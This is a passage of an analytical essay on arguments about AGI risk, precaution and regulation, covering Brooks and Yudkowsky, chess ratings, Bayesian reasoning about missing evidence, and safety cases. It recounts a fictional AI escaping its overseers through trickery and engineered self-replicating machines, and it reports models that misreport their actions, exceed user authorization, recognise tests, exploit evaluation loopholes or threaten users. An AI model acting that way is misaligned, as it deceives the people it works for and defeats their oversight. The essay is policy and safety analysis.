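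People may also understand a warning and carry on regardless. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, yet emissions remain a problem. Carlsmith also gives examples of restraint. Nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors, and scientists have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. Brooks could reasonably cite these cases, but they show only that correction sometimes works, which is less than he promised.

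### Predicting the winner without the moves

Roberts and Brooks are suspicious of people who are sure that a machine would win but cannot say how. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an example from chess. An amateur who plays Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can predict that he will lose even though he cannot predict its moves. If he could predict them, he could play as well as Stockfish himself.

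The rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess turns such predictions into numbers. It gives a player's expected score as

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If the players are equal, D is 0 and the expected score is 1/2. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. A lead of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, so the stronger player can expect about 99 points from 100 games. The formula uses no information about the moves, and it doesn't require an infinite lead for near-certain victory.

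This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a prediction of defeat must describe how it will happen. But a sceptic can ask where the 800 points came from. Ratings are calculated from recorded games, and nobody has ever faced an AGI, so nobody has a value for D. Anyone who says the machine would be far ahead of us is assuming a large D, and anyone who answers every proposed limit by imagining a smarter machine is raising D whenever the argument needs it. Researchers can test existing systems at hacking or persuasion, but the results are evidence only about those skills. Even within chess, ratings don't transfer easily. Chess programs are rated mostly on games against other programs, so a rating of 3,500 on their lists isn't equivalent to 3,500 among people.

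Chess also has fixed rules, so Stockfish cannot win by bribing the arbiter, nor can its opponent win by unplugging it. A conflict between people and an AGI would have no such rules. That would help the AGI, which is assumed to be better at finding moves that nobody had thought of. But it would also help people at first, because they would set the terms by deciding which computers the AGI ran on and what it could connect to.

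Chess players start with the same pieces, but in a conflict with a machine, people would start with all the factories, power stations and armies. A grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time to think would expect to beat the chess program Stockfish. Carlsmith makes the more general point that whether a grab for power succeeds depends on how strong the opposition is, as well as on the machine's ability. People's advantage would shrink if they handed over control of the factories and armies, as they might well do if the machine ran them better.

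The last condition is that the game leaves room for skill. Noughts and crosses doesn't, because anybody who knows the right replies can force a draw. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful ten-year-old, and it could not improve its chances in a fair lottery. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for such cases by restricting their definition to tasks with room for improvement. War, business, fraud and hacking clearly leave room for skill, since some people are already far better at them than others, though this doesn't show how far the best people are from perfect play.

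So one of the three conditions largely holds between people and an AGI, but the other two, recorded games and fixed rules, are missing. The chess example also only works if there is a contest. Stockfish plays to win because its programmers designed it to. Carlsmith, citing Russell, mentions suicide chess, in which the aim is to lose. A program for suicide chess will not start trying to win at ordinary chess as it becomes more intelligent. By the same reasoning, greater intelligence would not correct a bad goal in an AGI, nor would it by itself corrupt a good one. Anyone who expects a conflict needs a separate argument about how machines acquire their goals.

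### Where the limits nearly disappear

Brooks's complaint fits some of Yudkowsky's writing much better. In Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message*, people represent an AI and aliens represent us. The people live in a world where the average IQ is 140, and they notice that about once a second a star grows brighter or dimmer. The changes encode a picture, which takes a month and a half to arrive. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and from the first few, physicists work out much of the physics of another universe. The aliens who live there are slow and rather stupid, and they are running the people's universe as a simulation. The people trick them and escape.

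Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his evidence. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third video frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

Yudkowsky accepts that the machine would have limits. One bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty independent bits could single out one possibility from about a million. But a photograph can contain millions of bits, and the basic laws of physics can be stated briefly. Yudkowsky thinks that people who hear that something has a bound assume the bound must be modest. He writes that a supernova's power is also bounded, but a fire-resistant suit would not protect anyone from it.

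That is a fair reply to anyone who takes comfort merely from intelligence being finite. But Yudkowsky locates the bound using an ideal reasoner that checks every hypothesis a computer could express, which would take infinite computing power. No real machine could do this, and the argument doesn't show how close one could come. Yudkowsky himself would bet that no superintelligence will ever come close to making full use of its data, but he wouldn't bet at extreme odds because he doesn't trust himself to set limits on such a machine. In practice, this reluctance is very close to the attitude Brooks describes.

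The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues that more intelligence would not help because the webcam records the wrong things. According to Newton, two apples half a meter apart attract each other, but with a force of only a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. On video the apples fall side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against attraction between masses. To explain the fall by attraction, the machine would have to suppose that an object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apples lay out of view. To measure the attraction between ordinary objects in the 18th century, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

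As a further test, titotal shows the reader a picture of an apple and another of grass, asks how anyone could deduce general relativity from them, and then reveals that both are computer graphics. The programs that produced them contain no law of gravity that a viewer could discover.

This criticism works best against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. titotal takes him to mean that the machine would think general relativity fairly likely, but Yudkowsky says only that the machine would be considering it. One of titotal's own examples, that the apple might be falling because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, helps Yudkowsky. Einstein got to general relativity partly by noticing that people in a closed room could not tell gravity from acceleration, so a very good physicist might get from the apple to the beginnings of his theory. But a machine that had thought of the theory would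 still need to find out whether it was true before it could build anything that relied on it.

Some readers replied that general relativity might seem as simple as Newton's theory to a mind familiar with the mathematics. titotal answered that Einstein had Maxwell's equations and many experimental results to guide him, while the machine would have three pictures. In *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone had supported the claim by citing a program that found physical laws in data. A commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky rejected this evidence, calling the demonstration 5% intelligence and 95% rigged.

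titotal concedes that a real AGI would have far more to go on than three frames. It might be able to read everything that scientists have published. Yudkowsky's characters also depend on other people's experiments, since they learn a great deal from the aliens' physics papers. What makes them nearly unstoppable is speed. Half a billion years pass for them during three of the aliens' days, so they live about 60 billion times faster. That is some 6,000 times more than the ratio of ten million between processors and neurons, which is itself only a comparison of parts.

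The escape ends with rapid molecular engineering. The characters solve the aliens' equivalent of protein folding, send instructions to laboratories, and pay an unsuspecting helper to mix the vials that arrive in the post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better ones. The protein-folding step now looks less fantastic than it did in 2008, because by 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins accurately without being anything like a superintelligence. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had already worked out, the kind of dependence on experiments that titotal has in mind.

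In a later version of the scenario, Yudkowsky describes "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that multiply using sunlight and elements from the air, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at once. titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, reviewed the research on building such structures atom by atom, with help from Philip Moriarty, a physicist who had worked on it. titotal, who works on nanoscale simulations but is not a specialist in this field, found little experimental progress and doubted that an AGI could invent the technology quickly. *Grey goo is unlikely* raises the chemical objection that making an atom react in exactly the right place requires a large, carefully shaped group of other atoms around it, much like an enzyme. This counts against machines made of diamond, but not against dangerous self-copying things that use the enzymes in living cells, such as the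 pathogens that cause epidemics.

Yudkowsky defends the scenario as only a lower bound, arguing that a machine much smarter than he is would find a method at least as good. A lower bound has to be achievable, so the diamond machines don't set one if they would not work or would take decades of experiments. An engineered virus would make a better example, because viruses exist. titotal presents the review as a test of one proposed weapon and doesn't claim to have refuted the fear of AI. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on the diamond machines, because the methods he lists include theft, persuasion, ordinary weapons and selling useful services.

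### Goertzel's complaint

Ben Goertzel has spent much of his career trying to build AGI and was once Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. In a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he attacked what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who developed advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear logical argument for this claim. The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar complaint in his debate with Yudkowsky, which began in 2008. One of Hanson's contributions is titled "What Core Argument?".

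Goertzel therefore put together an argument himself from what people at the institute seemed to believe:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for the real ones.
- Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself very quickly, and people could do little to stop it.
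- Unless the machine has a provably safe design, this would very probably produce something with no respect for people's right to exist.

He found the claim about random minds fairly plausible and doubted the others. He wrote that human values have changed throughout history and seem robust to him. He thought rapid self-improvement was possible but could not estimate its probability, and he expected gradual progress toward the level at which it could begin. He doesn't mention that engineers do not pick minds at random, which weakens the claim about random minds.

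Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he objected that showing that something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. He also doubted that anyone could ever prove an AGI safe. He wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and learn from experiments with them before deciding whether to go further.

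Yudkowsky conceded part of the complaint three years later. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he wrote that nobody had formally modeled smarter agents producing still smarter ones, and he quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg on the "notable lack of models" of how it could happen. Carlsmith answered much more of the complaint in 2021. He set out the premises in order, gave reasons for and against them, and made an argument that didn't require random minds or rapid self-improvement. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) then matched its claims to his premises, looked for evidence, and found the evidence for extreme forms of power-seeking concerning but inconclusive.

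But Carlsmith did not argue that doom was nearly certain. Goertzel was disputing a claim about what happens if somebody builds AGI, so a fair comparison leaves out Carlsmith's doubt about whether anybody will. Without the 65% for that first step, Carlsmith's original estimates multiply to about 8%. To reach 90%, the other five steps would need to average about 98%, and he put two of them at 40%.

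Yudkowsky and Soares argue in a book that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. They say that developers grow AI systems by training and cannot choose the goals that result. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy, though people later invented sweeteners that supply none. The example shows well that selecting for one thing can produce a desire for another, but it only supports the claim that training can go wrong. They also argue that a superintelligence with nearly any strange goal would find a use for the matter and energy that people need to live. This is plausible if more resources would always serve the goal better, but not if a machine could achieve the goal with a few computers and then stop. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that training almost never produces such a limited goal, and an analogy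 with evolution cannot establish how often it would.

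## The case for caution when little is known

People can want AGI developers to take precautions without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty or having any view about how powerful an AGI would be. They can accept Brooks's point that nobody knows what an AGI could do. Their argument needs only two premises, that nobody has ruled out a disaster and that the disaster would be bad enough to justify some sacrifice to avoid it. The villager who wanted a barrier on the bridge reasoned this way. Her conclusion is modest, but the first premise is too weak because it is true of almost anything.

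### Weak and strong precaution

Governments brought the precautionary principle into environmental law because a chemical can do lasting damage before scientists have worked out how. Under the weak form of the principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for putting off precautions. The declaration that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro contains a well-known example, which covers threats of serious or irreversible damage and calls only for cost-effective measures.

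In its strong form, the case for caution is that uncertainty is itself a reason to act, so if nobody can rule out serious harm, people must take serious measures to prevent it. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) comes close to this, stating that risky activities should not go ahead where people do not fully understand the potential adverse effects.

The two forms place the burden of proof differently. Under the weak form, someone who wants a precaution still has to show that there is a threat and that the measure is worth its cost, but opponents can't reject it merely because the science is unsettled. Under the strong form, the developer has to show that the activity is harmless or stop. Brooks could accept the weak form without changing his mind about AGI, because he denies that anyone has shown a threat.

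The strong form, applied consistently, forbids everything, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Nobody can rule out that an AGI would kill everyone, so the principle forbids building one. It also forbids going without one, since a pandemic might kill billions unless an AGI designs a vaccine in time. The philosopher Neil Manson had made a related point about precautions in 2002. If the mere possibility of catastrophe requires a remedy, and the remedy might also cause a catastrophe, people must both adopt the remedy and refrain from it. A ban on AGI, for instance, could drive the work into secret military laboratories with worse safeguards.

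A defender of the strong form could say it applies only to using new technologies, not to doing without them. That removes the contradiction, but only by ignoring the people who would die in the pandemic.

Some philosophers doubt that precautions can be ranked from weaker to stronger. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) describes several precautionary practices in navigation and argues that nobody can rank them this way. A captain in fog, for example, might slow down, post a lookout or stay in port, and the best choice depends on what he might hit and what his passengers lose by waiting. The same is true of AGI, where the possible precautions range from filling in a form to a worldwide ban.

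### The plausibility threshold

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to find a version of the precautionary principle that was neither trivial nor absurd. He started from the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. People who always followed it would never cross a road, since they could die doing so. Gardiner therefore limited the rule with three conditions borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. People should use it only when they have no reliable probabilities, when they care little about gains beyond the minimum they can be sure of, and when the other options could turn out unacceptably badly. He also required that the outcomes they consider be realistic. The philosopher Henry Shue calls this kind of restriction an "anti-paranoia requirement".

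AGI meets some of these conditions better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that probabilities of extinction are unreliable helps to show that the first is met, although they meant it as a reason not to act on such numbers. Extinction is certainly unacceptable. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about a machine that could find a cure. Giving up AGI also doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, since a pandemic or a nuclear war could still happen.

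Brooks's objection concerns the requirement that the outcome be realistic. If he is right that fear of AGI rests on faith, the feared outcome does not meet this requirement and the argument for caution does not apply.

In MIT Technology Review, Brooks criticizes a forecast that robots would replace all but about 50,000 of a million or more American grounds and maintenance workers within 10 to 20 years. He asks how many robots were doing this work and how many realistic demonstrations there had been, and answers zero to both. This suggests how high he would set the threshold for evidence. His test is sensible for a forecast about lawn care, because employers and workers can adjust as the robots arrive. But it is too strict for an irreversible catastrophe, because waiting for a full demonstration would mean waiting until the catastrophe had happened.

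The history of the ozone layer suggests a better standard. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Scientists did not report the hole over Antarctica until 1985. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes at length the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who point out that people checked for damage because of the prediction. A threat can therefore be realistic before anyone has observed the harm, provided there is a mechanism that could cause it and some evidence for that mechanism's parts.

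The evidence about AGI is much thinner than the evidence about ozone was in 1974, because chemists could measure the reactions in a laboratory. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on emerging AI risks uneven. There is strong empirical evidence of harms from faked images and weaknesses in cybersecurity, but for risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on models, controlled laboratory studies and theory. One such risk is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. From evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet cause this but were improving in relevant abilities such as working autonomously.

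That is more than faith, and it is enough to pass a threshold meant to exclude paranoia. Passing the threshold makes it worth asking whether a particular precaution's benefits justify its drawbacks, but it doesn't show that the catastrophe is likely.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Most precautions remove only part of a danger, so the rule from the bridge example needs another term, *r*, for the share of the chance that the precaution removes. With *p* now the chance of catastrophe, *L* the loss and *C* the cost, the precaution pays if

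*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the loss is 1,000 units, and the precaution uses 1 unit and reduces the probability of the loss, *p*, by a tenth. The precaution is then worth taking when *p* × 0.1 × 1,000 is greater than 1, that is, when *p* is above 1%.

Even a 1% probability of disaster from AGI needs some positive support. Some people who favor caution say that any humble person should allow at least 1%, because nobody can be sure that AGI is more than ten years away or that humanity would survive it. But if someone assigned 1% to each of a hundred unrelated disasters merely because he could not rule them out, he would have to conclude that at least one would probably happen, since 1 − 0.99^100 is about 63%. There is some positive support in the case of AGI, because well-funded companies are trying to build it and experienced researchers such as Russell think it dangerous. This evidence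 is weak, since companies gain when investors believe they will succeed, and other experienced researchers disagree with Russell.

The calculation also leaves out the ambulance that might need the bridge. Let *q* be the chance of an equally large loss that AGI would have prevented, such as a pandemic, and let *d* be the share of that protection that the precaution gives up. The condition becomes

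(*p* × *r* − *q* × *d*) × *L* > *C*.

If *p* and *q* are both 5%, and *r* and *d* are both 0.1, the precaution prevents as much loss as it causes. The left side is zero, so people would pay 1 unit for no net benefit. If *q* is only 1%, the left side is (0.005 − 0.001) × 1,000, or 4, and the precaution is worth having. With *r* and *d* still at 0.1 and the same loss and cost, it is worth having only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than one percentage point.

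Someone who knows nothing about AGI has no reason to think that *p* exceeds *q* or that they are equal, so he cannot say whether the precaution is worthwhile or a waste of money. To decide, he needs some evidence that makes *p* and *q* unequal, such as a reason to think that AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one.

People who are especially concerned about bad outcomes still need this evidence. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Ambiguity-aversion is a dislike of relying on chances that nobody knows precisely. Risk-avoidance gives extra weight to worse outcomes even when the chances are known. The paper argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle.

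Neither attitude settles whether to take the precaution. Suppose that *p* and *q* could each be anything from zero to 10%. Without the precaution, the chance of a catastrophe is at worst 10%. With it, the chance is nine tenths of *p* plus a tenth of *q*, which is also at worst 10%. Giving catastrophes extra weight makes no difference either, because both options risk an equally bad one. The extra weight does matter if the precaution would sacrifice only prosperity, since people may reasonably refuse to accept a higher risk of extinction for faster growth.

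Evidence about the precaution can break the tie, even without evidence about AGI. Suppose *p* and *q* are both 5%, but the precaution is a short delay for testing that removes a tenth of the danger and gives up only a fiftieth of the protection. The left side is then (0.05 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.02) × 1,000, which is again 4. People who have no idea what an AGI would do may still know that a three-month delay is easier to undo than a thirty-year ban. This is the most promising form of the argument from ignorance and high stakes, and it gives much stronger support to precautions that are reversible and give up little than to drastic ones.

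### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 for a problem facing anyone who multiplies small chances by large losses. In one version, an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a thousand lives in return. The man puts the chance that this is true at less than one in a trillion, so he refuses. The stranger then promises to save a trillion trillion lives. Unless the man's estimate of the chance falls as fast as the number of lives grows, multiplying the two now favors handing over the wallet.

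Critics say that the case for precautions against AGI works in the same way, and it can. In the first calculation, with a loss of 1,000, the precaution was worth taking if the chance of the loss was above 1%. If someone raises the loss to a billion, perhaps by counting all the people who might ever live, a chance above one in a hundred million is enough. Hardly any evidence about AGI could then count against the precaution. Gardiner's threshold excludes the mugger's claim before any multiplication, because the mugger offers no mechanism by which a wallet could save anybody.

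But the argument does not have to rely on tiny chances. Carlsmith's estimate was 5% and later more than 10%, far above one in a trillion. A critic may reply that this estimate is unreliable, which may be true, but that does not make the risk low. A doctor who cannot tell whether a lump is malignant cannot conclude that the chance of cancer is negligible. To dismiss the fear of AGI as a mugging, a critic needs a reason to think the chance really is tiny. The blogger Scott Alexander accused the economist Tyler Cowen of skipping this step and treating radical uncertainty about AI as reassuring.

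### Evidence first, or rules that produce evidence

Governments face a practical version of the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change faster than evidence about their risks emerges. Acting too early may leave a government stuck with ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious danger. Their report places the burden of proof on neither side and recommends no particular policy, which may have made it easier for people who disagree to work on it. Kapoor and the computer scientist Stephen Casper belonged to the writing group, and Narayanan and Russell were senior advisers.

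Some politicians and researchers want evidence of risk before governments restrict AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, including several leading AI researchers, proposed that governments should require strong evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal policy". On this view, those who want to restrict AI bear the burden of proof, and developers can continue their work if the evidence remains inconclusive.

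Casper and colleagues reply that a government cannot simply wait for evidence, because the evidence it sees depends on who collects and publishes it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet. In one guide, lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a design fault could later help somebody sue. Past safety can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke up on its tenth, and those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect warnings.

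Casper and his co-authors separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban. But they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers all produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process regulation, none of which depends on a view about which AI risk is the most serious.

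This splits the burden of proof into two duties that people usually treat as one. Developers would have to supply evidence about their systems, and anyone who wanted to ban something would have to show that the evidence justified a ban. If they could not show this, the ban would be rejected.

Information can be worth paying for even when a strict precaution is not. Suppose a government thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be zero or 10%. As before, the loss is 1,000 and the precaution would cut the chance by a tenth, but now the precaution costs 7. Leaving aside any disasters that AGI would prevent, the precaution saves 10 if the danger is real and nothing if it is not, so the average saving is 5, which is less than the cost. If inspections could show which case was true, the government would adopt the precaution only when the danger was real, for a gain of 3. There is a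 50% chance of that, so the government should be willing to pay up to 1.5 for the inspections.

Inspections are less useful if dangerous systems can pass them. This could happen, since Bengio and colleagues report that models were increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use and were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often. Process rules are also more burdensome than Casper and colleagues sometimes suggest. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork from registration "practically negligible", which is fair, but independently assessing a large model takes more work than filling in a form.

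Casper and his co-authors compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. They point out that five of Bommasani's group, including an executive at Meta, had ties to companies that the group's article did not list, which is a reason to read it with care. But the tobacco companies were denying evidence that existed, whereas much of the evidence about AGI is missing. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men.

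The two camps agree more than the comparison implies. Bommasani's group also called for a registry of models and for incident reporting, though they gave regulators no definite role in either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes where AI researchers around the world agree, also calls on policymakers to set up reporting by developers that generates evidence.

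### Proof before building

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies, organized a much more demanding statement. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, Hinton and Steve Bannon among the supporters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organizers' own polling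 found 64% agreement and 5% support for the status quo.

Here those who want to build bear the entire burden of proof. If scientists remain divided, the ban stays in place. This is close to the strong precautionary principle, but it applies only to one kind of machine, so it doesn't forbid everything.

Critics object that the statement is too vague to become law, since it doesn't say how anyone would recognize a superintelligence in development or measure a consensus. They also doubt that scientists could learn to make such a machine safe without building something close to it. Goertzel, who had a similar doubt, wanted to experiment with early systems first. The proposed ban leaves some room for this because it covers only superintelligence, so researchers could still study weaker systems. But anyone who agrees with Yampolskiy that no proof of safety is possible should expect the ban to be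 permanent.

A ban that worked might remove much more of the danger than a reporting rule, but it would also give up much more of whatever protection a superintelligence could provide. Supporters of a ban therefore need better evidence that *p* is larger than *q* than supporters of a reporting rule do. If Brooks's doubts are right and nobody will be able to build a superintelligence for hundreds of years, a ban would give up very little in the meantime. It would also prevent very little, and governments would still have to pay for inspectors to enforce it.

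OpenAI proposed a burden of proof for developers that falls short of a ban. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), the company said that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successes, and a frontier run produces one of the world's most capable models. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

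In August 2026, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This followed a security incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that internal tests had found the model less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond what users had authorized. thezvi did not know whether OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases would be enough, but thought that carrying them out fully would be a great improvement.

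OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Brooks's complaint about unbuilt machines also applies here, since a safety case for a training run has to cover a model that will not exist until the run is over, whereas an aircraft maker can test the aircraft before it carries passengers. OpenAI can reduce the problem by checking the model repeatedly during training. These checks give useful warning if the model's behavior changes gradually and if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

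The proposal also leaves open who should judge the argument. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, that a model needs a safety review before it can advance to the next stage. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI therefore both makes the case for safety and decides whether it is good enough. In September, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, asked for mandatory national rules, which could provide an outside judge. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wanted "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection", almost the reverse of the demand for evidence first.

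At the end of November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities, and proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that they did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. OpenAI wants to set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's own figures because they come from its internal code. A regulator who used them would have to trust the same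 company that is supposed to demonstrate its safeguards are adequate.

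## When missing evidence counts as evidence

When a company's safety test finds nothing wrong, a regulator can take reassurance from the result if the test would probably have exposed a dangerous model. The result is nearly worthless if dangerous models usually pass. The same reasoning applies to what people have failed to observe about AGI. Brooks saw no sign of it in 2017, and nobody has found the limit of its power.

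Missing evidence is sometimes a good reason for a belief. Someone who looks in the refrigerator and sees no milk can reasonably conclude that there is none. *Reasoning about knowledge using defeasible logic* uses this example and presents the argument from ignorance in the form that the philosopher Douglas Walton gave it in 1996. Its premises are that nobody knows a claim to be true and that somebody would know if it were. Together they support the conclusion that the claim is false. People commit the fallacy when they draw that conclusion from the first premise alone.

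The second premise depends on how thorough the search was. Someone who finds no mention of Guyana in a full survey of rubber production in South America can conclude that Guyana is not a major producer, but reading only one page of the survey would not justify that conclusion. The kind of search matters too, since a glance into the refrigerator can rule out a bottle of milk but not salmonella.

In *Absence of evidence and evidence of absence* (2009), the philosopher Elliott Sober compares how probable an observation would be under rival hypotheses. He uses the astronomer Arthur Eddington's example of a net with holes ten inches wide, in which every fish caught is more than ten inches long. The catch can't show whether the lake contains smaller fish, because they would have escaped through the holes and the catch would look the same whether the lake was full of them or had none.

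In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford hold that arguments from ignorance are not all fallacies, but range from very weak to strong depending on their content. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" has much the same form as "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects", but the drug argument can be a good one if researchers have tested the drug properly. Their earlier paper, *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (2006), explains that the ghost argument is so weak because people doubt that any test could detect ghosts and think ghosts improbable to begin with.

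### Bayes' rule for a sign that did not appear

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let *H* be the claim that a dangerous general machine is feasible within some period, and P(*H*) its probability before anyone looks for signs. Let *a* be the chance that signs appear if *H* is true, and *b* the chance that misleading signs appear if it is false. When no sign appears, the new probability is

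P(*H* | no sign) = P(*H*)(1 − *a*) / [P(*H*)(1 − *a*) + (1 − P(*H*))(1 − *b*)].

Suppose P(*H*) is 30%, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, the machine is feasible in 300, and no sign appears in 30 of those. It is not feasible in the other 700, and no sign appears in 630 of those. The machine is therefore feasible in only 30 of the 660 futures without signs, so seeing no sign lowers the probability of *H* from 30% to about 4.5%.

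Now suppose that *a* is only 0.2, because such a machine would usually give little warning. Signs then fail to appear in 240 of the 300 futures in which it is feasible. The probability is 240 out of 870, or about 28%, so the search has barely changed it.

A missing sign lowers the probability whenever *a* is larger than *b*, but only slightly unless the search would probably have succeeded. If *a* and *b* are equal, the search is useless, like Eddington's net.

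Many weak results can add up. If ten independent searches each have the weaker values, 0.2 and 0.1, and all ten find nothing, the probability drops from 30% to about 12%. This calculation depends on the searches being independent. AI researchers have failed to build an AGI for decades, and if the same obstacle caused each failure, such as a lack of computing power, the later failures add little further evidence.

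In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects that scientists who study the distant past, such as geologists, often treat missing evidence as significant even when they had little expectation of finding any. He thinks they are right to do so, because a gap in the evidence gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses, such as whether the evidence could have survived. This is a good reason to investigate a gap, but until they do, they have only weak evidence that the thing was never there, as the calculation with the low value of *a* shows.

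### No sign of AGI, and no known limit

How much the lack of signs of AGI in 2017 mattered depends on the period being forecast. Laboratories would probably have had impressive early versions if AGI had been five years away, but there might have been nothing to see if it was forty years away.

Suppose someone in 2017 thought there was a 10% chance that AGI would become feasible within five years, a 20% chance that it would take between five and fifty years, and a 70% chance of neither. He put the chance of seeing signs in 2017 at 90% in the first case, 20% in the second and 10% in the third. If he saw none, the chance of AGI within five years fell to about 1%, while the chance of AGI in five to fifty years stayed at exactly 20%.

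The absence of signs therefore supported Brooks against people who expected AGI almost immediately. It did little to support his suggestion that superintelligence might be hundreds of years away, because 2017 would have looked much the same whether superintelligence was thirty or three hundred years away.

People can also see a sign and not recognize it. In June 2017, four months before Brooks's essay in MIT Technology Review, researchers at Google described the transformer, the type of neural network that large language models are built on. They presented it mainly as a better way to translate languages. An observer who counts only what looks like an early AGI has a lower *a* than one who can tell which technical results will matter.

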